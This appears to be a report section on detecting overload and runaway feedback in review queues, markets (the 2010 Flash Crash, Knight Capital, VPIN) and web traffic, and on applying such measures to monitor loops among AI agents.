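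The evidence for this loop is thin. Bergstrom and Gross suggest that it may explain why a change in reviewers' behaviour after the COVID-19 pandemic has lasted so long, since the review load would return to normal only slowly after a shock. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis* describes authors who submit unfinished work just to get reviews. Neither shows that worse reviewing caused more submissions. A conference could test this by sending a sample of papers to two separate groups of reviewers each year. If submissions grew faster after the groups began to disagree more, that would support the loop, though authors would also have to notice the decline in review quality.

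In Achim's model, a loop affects reviewing capacity instead. Reviewers give less time when they expect their work to contribute less to science, and they can receive more weak papers when papers are easier to produce. In the earlier example with 95 arrivals a day, a drop in capacity from 100 to 94 would make the backlog grow without limit. This loop is also theoretical, and the invitation figures do not show that reviewers are doing less in total.

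Some of the reports curl receives seem to lead to more reports. Stenberg writes that whenever the project announces vulnerabilities and their fixes, many researchers have AI models search for similar mistakes or for gaps in the fixes. curl could estimate this effect by counting how many new reports each fix leads to. But most of the flood probably has causes other than earlier reports. When curl refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, Stenberg saw no real slowdown at other projects whose security teams he belonged to, and in October he still described an "avalanche" at curl.

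AI agents could make such loops much faster. A researcher may need weeks to revise a rejected paper and choose another journal, but an agent told to keep submitting until a journal accepts the paper could do both in minutes. The agent would also automatically send more submissions as the chance of acceptance fell.

### What to count

The most informative single figure is the share of submissions that reviewers find valid, which is roughly equivalent to goodput for a server. In the last days before Clarkesworld closed submissions, it was 58%. Reviewer hours per valid item show how much work it takes to find each one. The table uses report volumes close to curl's and assumes that an invalid report takes one hour and a valid one ten, because the maintainers also have to write a fix and an advisory. The 15% for 2026 is also an assumption.

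| | Before 2025 | 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per month | 6 | 15 | 30 |
| Share valid | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| Reviewer hours per month | 14 | 22 | 71 |
| Hours per valid report | 16 | 29 | 16 |

The flood of invented reports in 2025 shows up in both the valid share and the hours per valid report. By mid-2026 both measures are back to normal, but the maintainers have five times as much work as before. A project therefore also has to compare the total hours its submissions require with the hours its reviewers have.

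The maintainers of a small project can take a long time to notice a fall in the share of reports that are valid. If a project receives six reports a month and 15% are valid, more than a third of months will have no valid report. Among 60 reports, the expected number of valid ones is nine at that rate and three if the rate falls to 5%. At the old rate, three or fewer would occur only about 1.5% of the time, so a count that low would be fairly clear evidence of a change, but collecting 60 reports would take ten months.

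The figure also depends on what counts as valid. Of the 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner, 11% were vulnerabilities but 91% identified some real problem. The curl project has also become stricter about calling minor flaws vulnerabilities, which lowers the valid share even if the reports stay the same. A project that changes its standard can reassess a sample of older reports to keep the figures comparable.

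Measuring the age of the oldest item in the queue doesn't require judging whether submissions are valid. If 120 submissions arrive each day and reviewers finish 100, that age grows by four hours a day. But one disputed report can stay open for months in a healthy queue, so the 90th-percentile age of waiting items is a steadier guide. Neither measure shows whether reviewers are keeping up by reading less carefully.

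Counting submissions per account can reveal one person who sends hundreds of items. But most people who send reports to curl have never sent the project anything before, so the average is close to one even in normal times. LWN reports that Stenberg tried banning people who used AI, but they could open a new account the next day. Counting an archive's papers by author name can also mislead, because some submitters list people as authors without their knowledge. A sudden rise in the share of submissions from new accounts may be more revealing, but it also occurs when a project becomes popular.

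Near-duplicates can show that many people are using similar tools on the same material. Comparing the wording misses reports that describe the same flaw differently, so a software project should compare the affected code instead. Slow fixes can also increase duplicates. If curl takes two months to fix a flaw instead of two weeks, other researchers have about four times as long to find it and report it again. Dividing duplicates by the number of days each flaw stayed open would separate this effect from a real increase in reporting.

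### Who pays for a shorter queue

The quickest response is to stop accepting submissions for a while. During curl's pause in July, one report reached Stenberg by private email, and he ignored it. No emergency arose, paying customers still received support, and the maintainers had time for other work. Stenberg acknowledged that nobody could yet be sure whether attackers had benefited. A pause gives staff a rest but does not address the source of the submissions.

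A journal could instead discard some papers at random before review. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) models a journal that publishes a fixed number of papers and shows that such a lottery makes the remaining reviews more accurate but loses some good papers. If the journal discards half of its submissions, a newcomer with one paper has a 50% chance of getting no review, compared with 3% for a laboratory that submits five. The lottery therefore rewards people who submit more papers, unless the journal also limits submissions per author, which requires a reliable way to identify authors.

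Fees would probably deter the senders Clarke described. At 12 cents a word, a 4,000-word story earns $480. If a chatbot's story has one chance in 10,000 of acceptance, the sender can expect to earn about five cents, so even a $1 fee would make submitting pointless. A beginner with a 1% chance could expect $4.80 and might still pay. But Clarke rejected fees because they would exclude too many legitimate authors. Stenberg also rejected them for curl, partly for the same reason and partly because refunds and international payments would create more work.

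Achim finds that fees tied to the scope of a paper can work very well in a simple example with two types of researcher. Bergstrom and Gross are more doubtful, because fees tend to select authors whose institutions can pay. They also expect a journal that charges more than its competitors to lose some of its best authors. In their model of a single journal, rejecting weak papers without review helps everyone. When journals share reviewers, each has too little reason to do this, because every review it requests also leaves reviewers with less time for the other journals.

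arXiv's endorsement rule replaces money with personal contacts. A doctoral student can usually ask a supervisor, while an independent researcher may not know any established author in the field. Someone also has to judge whether each newcomer deserves an endorsement, so part of the moderators' work moves to people whose hours arXiv does not count.

The one-year suspension is based on authors' behaviour rather than their status. It is easy to check whether a cited paper exists, so honest newcomers who check their work face little risk of suspension. Experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that screening tools are useful only for a short time because AI systems improve and users adapt to the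 checks.

Automatic screening can wrongly exclude people too. Suppose Clarkesworld had used a detector that caught 95% of machine-written stories and wrongly flagged 2% of genuine ones. It would have caught 475 of the 500 machine-written stories and flagged 14 of the 700 genuine ones. If the magazine banned everyone the detector flagged, an established writer banned by mistake could complain to the editor, but a beginner might give up. Having a person look briefly at all 489 flagged stories would avoid most of this harm.

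Reviewers can no longer safely screen submissions by how well they are written. Achim cites research by Kusumegi and colleagues, who found that more sophisticated prose was associated with a lower chance of publication among manuscripts written with a language model's help, but a higher chance among those written without it. The curl project can use a better test, because many reports now include a short program that triggers the flaw. Running the program in isolation takes little effort and shows whether the problem is real, but a person still has to decide whether it is a vulnerability or just a bug.

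*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) proposes increasing reviewing capacity along with submissions. After an optional AI check, each submission must name a peer who will read for the conference. Peers rank short summaries in batches of ten, which takes about an hour per batch, and 20 peers see each summary, so this stage takes about two hours of peer time per paper. Only the finalists receive three full reviews of two hours each. If a quarter of papers reach that stage, the average is 3.5 hours per paper, compared with 6 if every paper were fully reviewed. The supporting simulations assume that a summary reveals a paper's quality as well as the full text does, which may be least true of AI-generated papers. Newcomers would also have to find a willing peer.

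curl is trying to widen its pool of reviewers without asking anything more of the people who submit. Since 26 October 2026 it has handled vulnerabilities of low and medium severity in public, so that anyone can help to assess reports and check fixes. Stenberg accepts that attackers will learn of these flaws slightly earlier. He expects the amount of work per report to stay the same, but hopes that more people will share it.

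## What market surveillance measures besides price

Projects like curl have no price to watch, so they count reports and reviewer hours. Market supervisors watch prices but also count orders, trades and cancellations, because a falling price doesn't show who is trading or why. On 6 May 2010, a trading program helped cause a crash by relying on one of these counts when it was misleading, while other counts showed what was going wrong.

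### Fourteen seconds on 6 May 2010

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official account by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators of futures and shares. Much of it concerns the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

Worries about Greek debt had already unsettled the markets that day. Standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. in New York. Two minutes later, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It had set its selling program to aim for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

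The first buyers probably included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and hold little for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then tried to sell them. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they traded nearly 140,000 contracts while reducing their holdings by only about 2,000. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. If 30,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the sales target under this program's rule is about 2,700 for the next. If trading firms then pass contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 60,000, the target rises to 5,400, even though there are no new buyers.

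From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts. The price fell another 1.7%. Standing offers to buy had fallen to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices steadied soon afterwards.

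The regulators' staff concluded that high trading volume, which in this case suggested plenty of buyers, is not a reliable sign of how easily a market can absorb a sale. Standing offers were a better guide because they measure the market's spare capacity, and they had more than halved before the fund sold anything. But before treating such a drop as an alarm, a supervisor would need to know how often standing offers halve on days when traders are nervous.

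### Gross activity and net change

The trading in those 14 seconds suggests a general measure, which divides all activity by the change it leaves behind. If *xᵢ* is the size of each trade, positive for a purchase and negative for a sale, the gross-to-net ratio is

*R* = Σ|*xᵢ*| / |Σ*xᵢ*|

For the high-frequency traders, the ratio of contracts traded to net change in holdings was about 140,000/2,000 = 70 between 2:41 and 2:44, and about 27,000/200 = 135 in the 14 seconds. Every one of the 27,000 contracts had a buyer and a seller, and the 200 is the net change in the traders' combined holdings. A New York Times summary quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010) mistakenly states that only 200 contracts were actually bought or sold.

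A high ratio is normal for high-frequency traders. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared 6 May with the previous three days and found that these traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. A supervisor therefore has to compare the ratio with the same firms' usual figures.

The ratio also rises with the number of trades. If every trade is for one contract and is equally likely to be a purchase or a sale, the net change after *N* trades is typically about √*N*, so the ratio is also about √*N*. That gives 10 after 100 trades and 164 after 27,000, so 135 is unremarkable by this standard. If each trade were for five contracts, the same volume would give about 73, and 135 would be somewhat high. A monitor should therefore compare periods with similar numbers of events. The figures for 6 May are alarming mainly because such trading made up half of the market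 while standing offers had almost disappeared.

Trades between members of a group don't change the group's total holdings, so a group that trades only internally always has a net change of zero. The monitor therefore has to calculate the ratio for each account, or for a group that also trades with outsiders.

The ratio transfers most easily to orders for goods. Suppose 1,000 buying agents each order one item from the cheapest seller, cancel when that seller raises its price, order from a second seller, cancel again and settle on a third. They have placed 3,000 orders and cancelled 2,000, so 1,000 items remain on order and the ratio is 5. If 5,000 customers each order one item and nobody cancels, the total number of orders and cancellations is still 5,000, but the ratio is 1.

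For **file edits**, gross activity is the number of words added and removed. The monitor should measure net change by counting the words that someone would have to add and remove to get from the first version to the last. Change in length would be a poor measure, because replacing 100 bad words with 100 good ones leaves the length unchanged. That correction has a gross activity of 200, a net change of 200 and a gross-to-net ratio of 1. If two agents swap the same two 100-word paragraphs in and out 21 times, gross activity is 4,200 and the ratio is 21. After 20 swaps, the document is back where it started and the ratio is infinite, so it is more practical to divide net by gross, which gives a number between 0 and 1. This also catches three agents that take turns installing their own versions, even though none of them restores what the previous one removed. It does not catch a document that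 keeps growing, like the agents' constitution that reached nearly 10,000 words, because net change grows along with gross activity.

A message has no opposite that could cancel it, so the nearest equivalent to a gross-to-net ratio is the number of messages divided by the number of facts about the task that they settled, such as a price or a delivery date. This ratio would still be high if 300 messages had settled only two facts, whereas the count of turns without progress restarts whenever an agent settles something trivial. Nobody appears to have tested gross-to-net ratios on AI agents, so each operator would have to find its own normal range.

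### Orders that never become trades

Exchanges also compare the number of orders with the number of trades. A firm that sends a total of 1,000 orders, changes and cancellations but completes only 10 trades has an order-to-trade ratio of 100. Exchanges watch this ratio partly to detect quote stuffing, in which a trader sends a flood of orders and cancels them almost at once. Quote stuffing can slow the exchange for other traders.

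Whether quote stuffing contributed to the crash of 6 May is in dispute. Compliance Week (2010) quotes critics who thought it played an active part in the final drop. They calculated that 5,000 quotes a second would be no problem for one stock, but the same rate for about 4,000 stocks on nine exchanges would produce 180 million a second. They proposed that every quote remain valid for at least 50 milliseconds. According to ForexLive (2010), the regulators' report concluded that deliberate attempts to overwhelm exchanges played no role, and that most of the activity consisted of traders withdrawing their quotes. But the exchanges did have trouble keeping up, and when that happens, even prices can reach the public too late to serve as an alarm. For more than five minutes from 2:44 p.m., the New York Stock Exchange's public quotes in 1,665 securities were 5 to 20 seconds late or worse, while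 its private feeds averaged 0.008 seconds late.

Under European rules that took effect in January 2018, trading venues had to calculate and cap a version of each member's order-to-trade ratio, and limit how many orders a member could send per second. Before then, some exchanges had charged a fee to members with high ratios. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard studied such a fee in Oslo in *Throttling Hyperactive Robots* (2018). Ratios fell, while the gap between buying and selling prices and the volume of standing offers hardly changed. They contrasted this with Italy and Canada, where comparable measures had made trading more expensive, and suggested that differences in design might explain the different outcomes. A firm that keeps standing offers open has to update them whenever the market moves, so a badly designed fee can penalize the firms that other traders rely on.

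A buying agent that asks ten suppliers for a quote and orders from one also has a ratio of 10, for good reason. The agents that sent Anthropic's job queue about 20,500 requests for every accepted job are a much clearer case of runaway behavior. A minimum interval of 50 milliseconds would have cut their request rate by only a third, since it allows 20 requests a second and each program was sending 30. A limit on the message rate can also block the messages that would end an episode, so cancellations and requests to stop should be exempt.

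The order-to-trade ratio would not have revealed the high-frequency trading during the 14 seconds on 6 May, because the traders' orders became trades. Detecting it requires the gross-to-net ratio, which misses quote stuffing because cancelled orders don't change anyone's holdings.

### VPIN and the argument over its warning

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara designed the volume-synchronised probability of informed trading, or VPIN, to warn of trouble before the price falls. Every trade has a buyer and a seller, but usually one of them initiates it by accepting the other's standing offer. If one side initiates almost all the trades, the firms that make standing offers may be losing money to better-informed traders, and may withdraw.

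The calculation divides trading into buckets that each contain the same number of contracts, *V*, however long they take to fill. In each bucket, *B* is the number of contracts traded on a buyer's initiative and *S* the number traded on a seller's. VPIN is the average imbalance over the last *n* buckets:

VPIN = (1/*n*) Σ |*B* − *S*| / *V*

If buyers initiate trades for 30,000 of the contracts in a 40,000-contract bucket and sellers initiate trades for the other 10,000, the bucket has an imbalance of 0.5. A bucket of that size holds about a fiftieth of an average day's trading in the E-mini.

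The usual trading data don't show whether the buyer or the seller initiated a trade, so VPIN relies on a guess. The original version compared each minute's last price with the previous minute's. If the price had risen, it counted all the contracts traded in that minute as buying.

Easley and colleagues claimed in 2011 that VPIN was in its top 10% by 11:55 a.m. on 6 May, in its top 5% by 1:08 p.m., and at its highest level in the E-mini's history by 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the crash began. Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated VPIN from a complete record of E-mini trades from January 2008 to July 2010. They found that it peaked only after the crash. Just before the crash it was about 0.53, a level it had exceeded on 26 earlier days, or about once a month.

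Andersen and Bondarenko also found that VPIN rises when trading is heavy, even if buying and selling are balanced. Suppose each minute's volume counts entirely as buying or entirely as selling, at random. If 4,000 contracts change hands every minute, a bucket of 40,000 covers ten minutes, and its average imbalance is about 0.25 because most of the random errors cancel. At 20,000 contracts a minute, the bucket covers only two minutes and the average is 0.5. VPIN doubles although only the pace of trading has changed. When they classified blocks of equal volume instead of minutes, this effect almost disappeared, and higher VPIN went with lower volatility instead of higher. They acknowledge that heavy trading can be a response to an imbalance, so this does not prove that VPIN contains no information.

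In a rejoinder also titled *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) said that their critics had attacked a method they did not advocate, and that independent research supported VPIN. By then they preferred a newer version, which splits each period's volume between buying and selling according to the size of the price change. They also maintained that VPIN had stayed above its 99% level for more than an hour before the crash.

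Andersen and Bondarenko responded in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013), which circulated before the rejoinder reached print. They pointed out that their article had also tested the newer version. By their calculation, the original version was at its 95.3% level an hour before the crash, and the newer one was at only 78.7%. They argued that a measure based on price changes is bound to predict further price changes, because volatile periods tend to last, and that VPIN adds nothing after controlling for current volatility. They also questioned the independence of the supporting research, because López de Prado was affiliated with the laboratory behind some of it.

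Even a genuine reading at the 99% level would be a weaker warning than it sounds. VPIN produces about 50 values a day, so on average one value every two days is in the top 1%. High values cluster, so they fall on fewer days than that average suggests. Andersen and Bondarenko found that the newer version reached the 99% level on 3.1% of days, or about eight days a year. It reached the 90% level, which Easley and colleagues had used in an example of a rule for halting trading, on about 16% of days, or roughly 40 days a year.

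Andersen and Bondarenko make the stronger case about the warning, because they show how often the same signal appeared without a crash. They also compared VPIN with a simpler indicator, the VIX index of expected volatility divided by its average over the previous month. At 2 p.m. this indicator was close to its 99% level, while the newer VPIN was at about 80%. Someone who builds an indicator for AI agents should similarly check whether it predicts anything that a plain message count does not. A monitor that labels each minute's messages by their most common type would repeat VPIN's original mistake, because its readings would become more extreme whenever traffic was heavy.

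### The emails at Knight Capital

The most useful warning may be inside the company that causes the problem. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight, a large American broker, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had installed new software on its order router, the system that splits customers' orders and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, which still contained an old function called Power Peg, and the new orders happened to activate it. Power Peg had once counted the shares bought for each customer and stopped when the order was complete. Knight had moved this counter in 2005 without testing the function again, and Power Peg no longer stopped. While handling 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of orders to exchanges,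 which led to 4 million trades.

Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to find the fault afterwards.

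Once trading began, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The monitoring program did not raise an alarm or display the limit, and it ran late when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not tell where the positions came from. While trying to fix the fault, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which then began to run Power Peg as well.

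Knight didn't compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The 4 million trades amount to about 19,000 per customer order. Each order generated an average of seven trades a second, which would have exceeded even a generous limit of 1,000 trades per order within two and a half minutes. Comparing shares would have been faster still and needs no baseline, because the shares traded for an order should never exceed the shares ordered. The gross-to-net ratio would have been less useful, since Knight was building up large unwanted positions. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to the router.

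In 37 stocks, the price also moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Outsiders could see these movements but could not tell that one broker's faulty server was causing them.

### What a shared record makes possible

Finding out who was behind a price movement requires an audit trail, a record of orders and trades that identifies who made them. For the E-mini, Kirilenko and colleagues had the buyer's and seller's account, the price, the quantity and the time of every trade. The times were accurate only to the second, so a sequence number showed which trades came first within each second. The public can see prices and quantities but not the accounts.

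"The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market" sorts accounts by how they behaved from 3 to 5 May 2010, then follows the same accounts through the crash on 6 May. That day, the link between price changes and holdings changed for ordinary market makers but not for high-frequency traders, which trade a larger share of the volume. Totals for the whole market would have hidden this difference.

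The E-mini trades on a single exchange, whereas American shares trade on many. In *Consolidated Audit Trail*, a proposal made within weeks of the crash, the SEC judged existing audit trails to be limited in scope and effectiveness. A single trail that follows each order across firms and exchanges would help supervisors detect manipulation spread over several of them, and would let them calculate order-to-trade and gross-to-net ratios for all of a firm's activity. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012, but brokers did not start reporting until 2020.

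Even a complete audit trail takes time to interpret. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) came out 12 days after the crash, and the final report nearly five months after it. The trail also shows who traded with whom but not why, so the regulators had to interview trading firms to learn why they had stopped making offers. AI agents' logs could record the cause directly if each message carried a trace identifier.

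### What carries over to agents

Markets are much easier to supervise in other respects. An order to buy 100 shares means the same thing at every exchange, so a supervisor can add up purchases and subtract sales. Agents' purchases and API calls are fairly standardised within one platform, but two agents can arrange a delivery in any words they like, and someone has to decide which words represent a change.

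Trading accounts also last long enough to have a history. Kirilenko and colleagues could use three earlier days as a baseline because the same accounts were active on the fourth. An operator can start 1,000 agents in the morning and delete them by noon, so none of them has a baseline. If together they make 20,000 pointless requests, split evenly, each makes only 20. A platform can instead add up the requests from each operator's agents, if it knows which operator runs each agent.

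The law requires brokers to control their access to the market, and it requires both brokers and exchanges to report what happens there. Most operators of AI agents have no comparable duty. A marketplace could require them to keep logs as a condition of access, but the logs would cover only their activity on that marketplace.

Knight had standard messages, a registered identity and a legal duty to control its orders, and still missed 97 emails. Comparing the orders its router sent with the orders customers had placed would have stopped the router, and Knight could have done this with only its own data. An operator can likewise compare its agents' purchases with what their users requested, and refuse the 41st chair when someone asked for 40. This is harder when the request sets no quantity, since a research question might reasonably take five searches or 200.

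## Telling a legitimate surge from a pathological one

An operator can compare its agents' actions with what their users requested, but the administrator of a website receiving the traffic can usually see only the traffic. Web administrators had this problem long before AI agents. When a popular news site links to a small website, thousands of real visitors may arrive at once and overload the server, which is called a flash crowd. A denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a server to make it unusable, can produce the same total volume of traffic. The administrator wants to block the attack without turning away real visitors.

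### Differences in the server logs

Jung, Krishnamurthy and Rabinovich (2002), in *Flash Crowds and Denial of Service Attacks*, looked for differences between legitimate surges and attacks in old server logs. A site where television viewers could play along with a show received 9.2 million of the day's 13 million requests in 100 minutes. Another site, which carried the results of Chile's 1999 presidential election, received 2.4 million requests in under five hours. Of the attack logs, two contained attempts to guess passwords and five contained requests from computers infected with the Code Red worm.

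| | Flash crowds | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting computers | Increase along with requests | One at a time (passwords) or many (Code Red) |
| Requests per computer | Fall | Constant, and up to 1,000 a minute (passwords) |
| Share of networks seen before | 43% and 83% | 0% to 14% (Code Red) |
| Files requested | Many, a few of them very popular | One to three |

Requests per computer fell during the flash crowds because the servers slowed and people waited longer for each page. The comparison with earlier visitors works only for whole networks, since most individual computers were new in every case. Someone on a university's network, for example, has probably visited the site before.

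Jung and colleagues suggested that an overloaded server could use these differences to decide which requests to drop, but acknowledged that this would be unfair to visitors from small networks. Their evidence is limited, because the Code Red logs contained only 28 to 192 infected computers at the sites where they could compare networks, and the worm had picked its targets at random. Traffic from an attacker using hijacked computers in the same networks as a site's customers would look much more like a crowd. Wendell and Freedman (2011), in *Going Viral*, noted that published evidence on flash crowds still came from a few isolated events, and studied thousands of flash crowds themselves.

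### Entropy

Entropy measures in a single number how widely traffic is spread over senders, recipients or files. If value *i* occurs *nᵢ* times among *S* observations, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ (*nᵢ*/*S*) log₂(*nᵢ*/*S*)

Suppose a platform carries eight messages. If one agent sent them all, the entropy of the senders is 0. If eight agents sent one each, it is log₂ 8, or 3. If one agent sent five and three others sent one each, it is 0.42 + 3 × 0.375, or about 1.55. Raising 2 to the power of 1.55 gives an effective number of senders of 2.9. This is the same measure as the effective number of choices used for herding.

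Lakhina, Crovella and Diot (2005), in *Mining Anomalies Using Traffic Feature Distributions*, calculated entropy every five minutes for traffic on two research networks. In three weeks of traffic on the American network, Abilene, they found 444 unusual events, 258 of which showed up only in the entropy. None of the 58 scans, in which someone probes computers for weaknesses, showed up in the traffic volume. About 10% of the 444 were false alarms.

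Entropy was less useful for separating flash crowds from attacks. Both concentrate traffic on one destination, and the entropy of the source addresses varied so much within each type that the two overlapped. When software grouped the events by entropy, it put 13 of the 27 denial-of-service attacks in the same group as 159 large data transfers, most of which were routine speed tests. There were only nine flash crowds, and Lakhina and colleagues had identified them with a simplified version of the rules from Jung and colleagues, so they are not an independent test of those rules.

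### The shape of the rise and fall

As with price jumps, the shape of a burst of activity may show how it started. After the Asian tsunami of December 2004, internet searches for "tsunami" jumped and then faded slowly. Searches for a Harry Potter film grew before its release and declined almost symmetrically afterwards.

In *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, Crane and Sornette (2008) tested this idea on nearly 5 million YouTube videos over eight months. About 90% of the videos had little activity or random fluctuations. The other 500,000 or so had bursts, which Crane and Sornette compared with the predictions of a Hawkes process. In the table, *n* is the branching ratio and *t* is the number of days since the peak.

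| Cause of the burst | Growth before the peak | Decline | Day 10 compared with day 1 | Share of views on the peak day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside event, *n* below 1 | Very little | 1/*t*^1.4 | 4% | Over 80% |
| Outside event, *n* near 1 | Very little | 1/*t*^0.6 | 25% | 20% to 80% |
| Word of mouth, *n* near 1 | Strong | 1/*t*^0.2 | 63% | Under 20% |

These are typical values, and a single curve is weak evidence of how a burst started. In *Hawkes process as a model of social interactions*, Mitchell and Cates (2009) simulated bursts that began with an outside event. The averages of 700 simulations followed the predicted curves. But when *n* was below 1, the decline was at first about as slow as when *n* was 1. The real videos also varied far more than the model could explain. And the decline comes too late to help someone who has to decide while activity is still rising.

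Even a correct classification would not show whether a burst is harmful. A video that spreads by word of mouth is a cascade, but people are choosing to watch it.

### When the visitors are agents

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, says that a person might visit five websites before buying something, while an AI service might visit 5,000, according to InfoCom's *Η Cloudflare βλέπει τα bots να περνούν μπροστά από τους ανθρώπους online* (2026). Suppose 1,000 shoppers each send an agent to the same 5,000 shops and then buy one item. Each shop gets 1,000 visits but averages only a fifth of a sale. That ratio of visits to sales looks like a runaway, although every visit was for a real customer.

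The number of visiting computers is also a poor guide to the number of people. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) asked AI services about pages on two websites the researchers ran. OpenAI's and Anthropic's services typically sent one request per question, and each service's requests came from one or two cloud networks. xAI's service typically sent six requests per question and identified itself as an ordinary browser, and its requests came from more than a thousand networks in total. If 600 people each asked one question, OpenAI's service would send about 600 requests from very few networks, which could look like an attack. xAI's would send about 3,600 requests from many networks, which could look like a crowd several times the real size.

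Real interest can also produce almost no traffic. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's service kept a copy of each page for about 30 minutes and used it to answer other customers. A thousand people could therefore ask about a concert within the same half hour, and the ticket seller would receive a single request.

The other signs have similar problems. A site has almost always had visits from a large AI company's network before, whether the company's agents are now serving a crowd or stuck in a loop, but a new company's first customers arrive from an unfamiliar network. Agents looking up a concert all need the same ticket page, so their requests are as concentrated as the Code Red worm's.

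Scheduled jobs, such as hourly checks of a supplier's stock, cause identical bursts that resemble the steady request rates of the attackers in the old logs. But a regular burst isn't necessarily harmless. *High-Speed Generation of Periodic Traffic Patterns on P4TG* (2026) cites a study of an internet exchange in which 27% of denial-of-service attacks came in pulses. A platform can ask operators to register their scheduled jobs and check whether the bursts stay the same size. If an hourly job that should make 1,000 calls makes 1,300 on one run and 1,700 on the next, it may be retrying or setting off other jobs.

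*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) tested six software frameworks for web agents and found that no single feature was enough to identify them. A classifier that combined request timing, connection details and behaviour on the page distinguished agents, crawlers and people with 100% accuracy on the researchers' own test site, but it could be less accurate with unfamiliar agents. Identifying a visitor as an agent also doesn't show whether anyone needs its visit.

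### Who publishes the traffic figures

Bots made 57.5% of web requests in June 2026, according to Cloudflare figures reported in *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance* (Shrivastava, 2026). The security company Imperva put the automated share above 53% in 2025. Fastly, another company that delivers web traffic, reported that requests from AI bots rose by about 30% between January and May. *Do AI bots now outnumber humans online?* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, calling the company's data "a bit messy". It also notes that Cloudflare's figure counts requests, so it does not show that people spend less time online than bots do. *terms.txt* (2026) warns that such figures count different things and do not isolate AI agents.

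These companies sell bot-management services, so they benefit if website owners worry about automated traffic. Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026) reports that Prince was also encouraging publishers to charge bots for access. The figures may still be right, but a website needs its own baseline.

A small site's traffic can differ greatly from these averages. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) estimates that AI bots and crawlers made up 80% to 95% of the traffic to an organisation that publishes water-quality data for New York State. The bots slowed the server for human visitors. The estimate relies on signs such as visits at regular intervals and traffic from all over the world, so it could include harmless scheduled jobs.

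### The three curves again

In the opening example, a platform's traffic doubled every hour. The cause could have been concert enquiries, questions about a confusing notice, or agents answering one another in a loop. The table shows which measurements can tell these causes apart.

| Measurement | Concert or notice? | Concert or loop? | Notice or loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total messages | No | No | No |
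| Shape of the rise | No | No | No |
| Entropy of senders | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Branching ratio from reply links | No | Yes | Yes |
| Share of messages that a person requested | Yes | Yes | No |

The shape of the rise could mislead the platform. News of the concert spreads among people by word of mouth, so the curve may look as if the messages were causing one another. CASPIAN's amplification measure can also rise during a harmless burst.

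If 8,000 agents send one message each, the entropy of the senders is about 13 bits, whether they are asking about the concert or the notice. If 50 agents in a loop send the same total in equal shares, the entropy is only 5.6 bits. But a loop that keeps drawing in new agents can have high entropy too.

The branching ratio and the share of messages that a person requested together distinguish all three cases. The ratio is about 2 for the loop and about 0 for the others. Nearly every message about the concert traces back to a person's request, while nobody requested the queries about the notice. The platform needs the agents' operators to report which messages people requested, and an operator could get this wrong or lie.

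### Slowing some messages on purpose

A platform can also test for a loop without reply links or information from operators. It can divide its conversations into two halves at random and slow down one half. A change in outside demand would affect both halves, so a difference between them must come from the slowdown or from chance. *Response Functions to Critical Shocks in Social Sciences* uses the same logic in a simulation, measuring the effect of a disturbance by comparing a disturbed population with an undisturbed one.

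Suppose the platform accepts every message in one half but holds back a random 10% until the test ends. The held messages cannot draw replies during the test, so *n* falls by a tenth. Each message with an outside cause used to lead to an average of 1/(1 − *n*) messages, including itself, and now leads to 1/(1 − 0.9*n*).

| *n* before the test | Messages per outside cause, before | During the test | Change |
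|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | −9% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.3 | −47% |

The number of new messages about the concert or the notice would stay the same, because none of them depends on an earlier message. The loop would grow by a factor of 1.8 an hour instead of 2, and after three hours it would be 27% smaller than it would have been without the test. If two agents always answer each other's messages with exactly one reply, the platform would interrupt their exchange after ten messages on average. The test can also detect a loop that runs partly through a shared document or another company's system, where reply links are missing.

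The result is clear only if there is enough traffic. At *n* = 0.9, the standard deviation of a message count over a long period is ten times the square root of its average. A count that averages 100 messages has a standard deviation of 100, which would hide a 47% drop. With an average of 10,000 messages, the standard deviation is 1,000, or 10% of the average, and the same drop would be easy to see.

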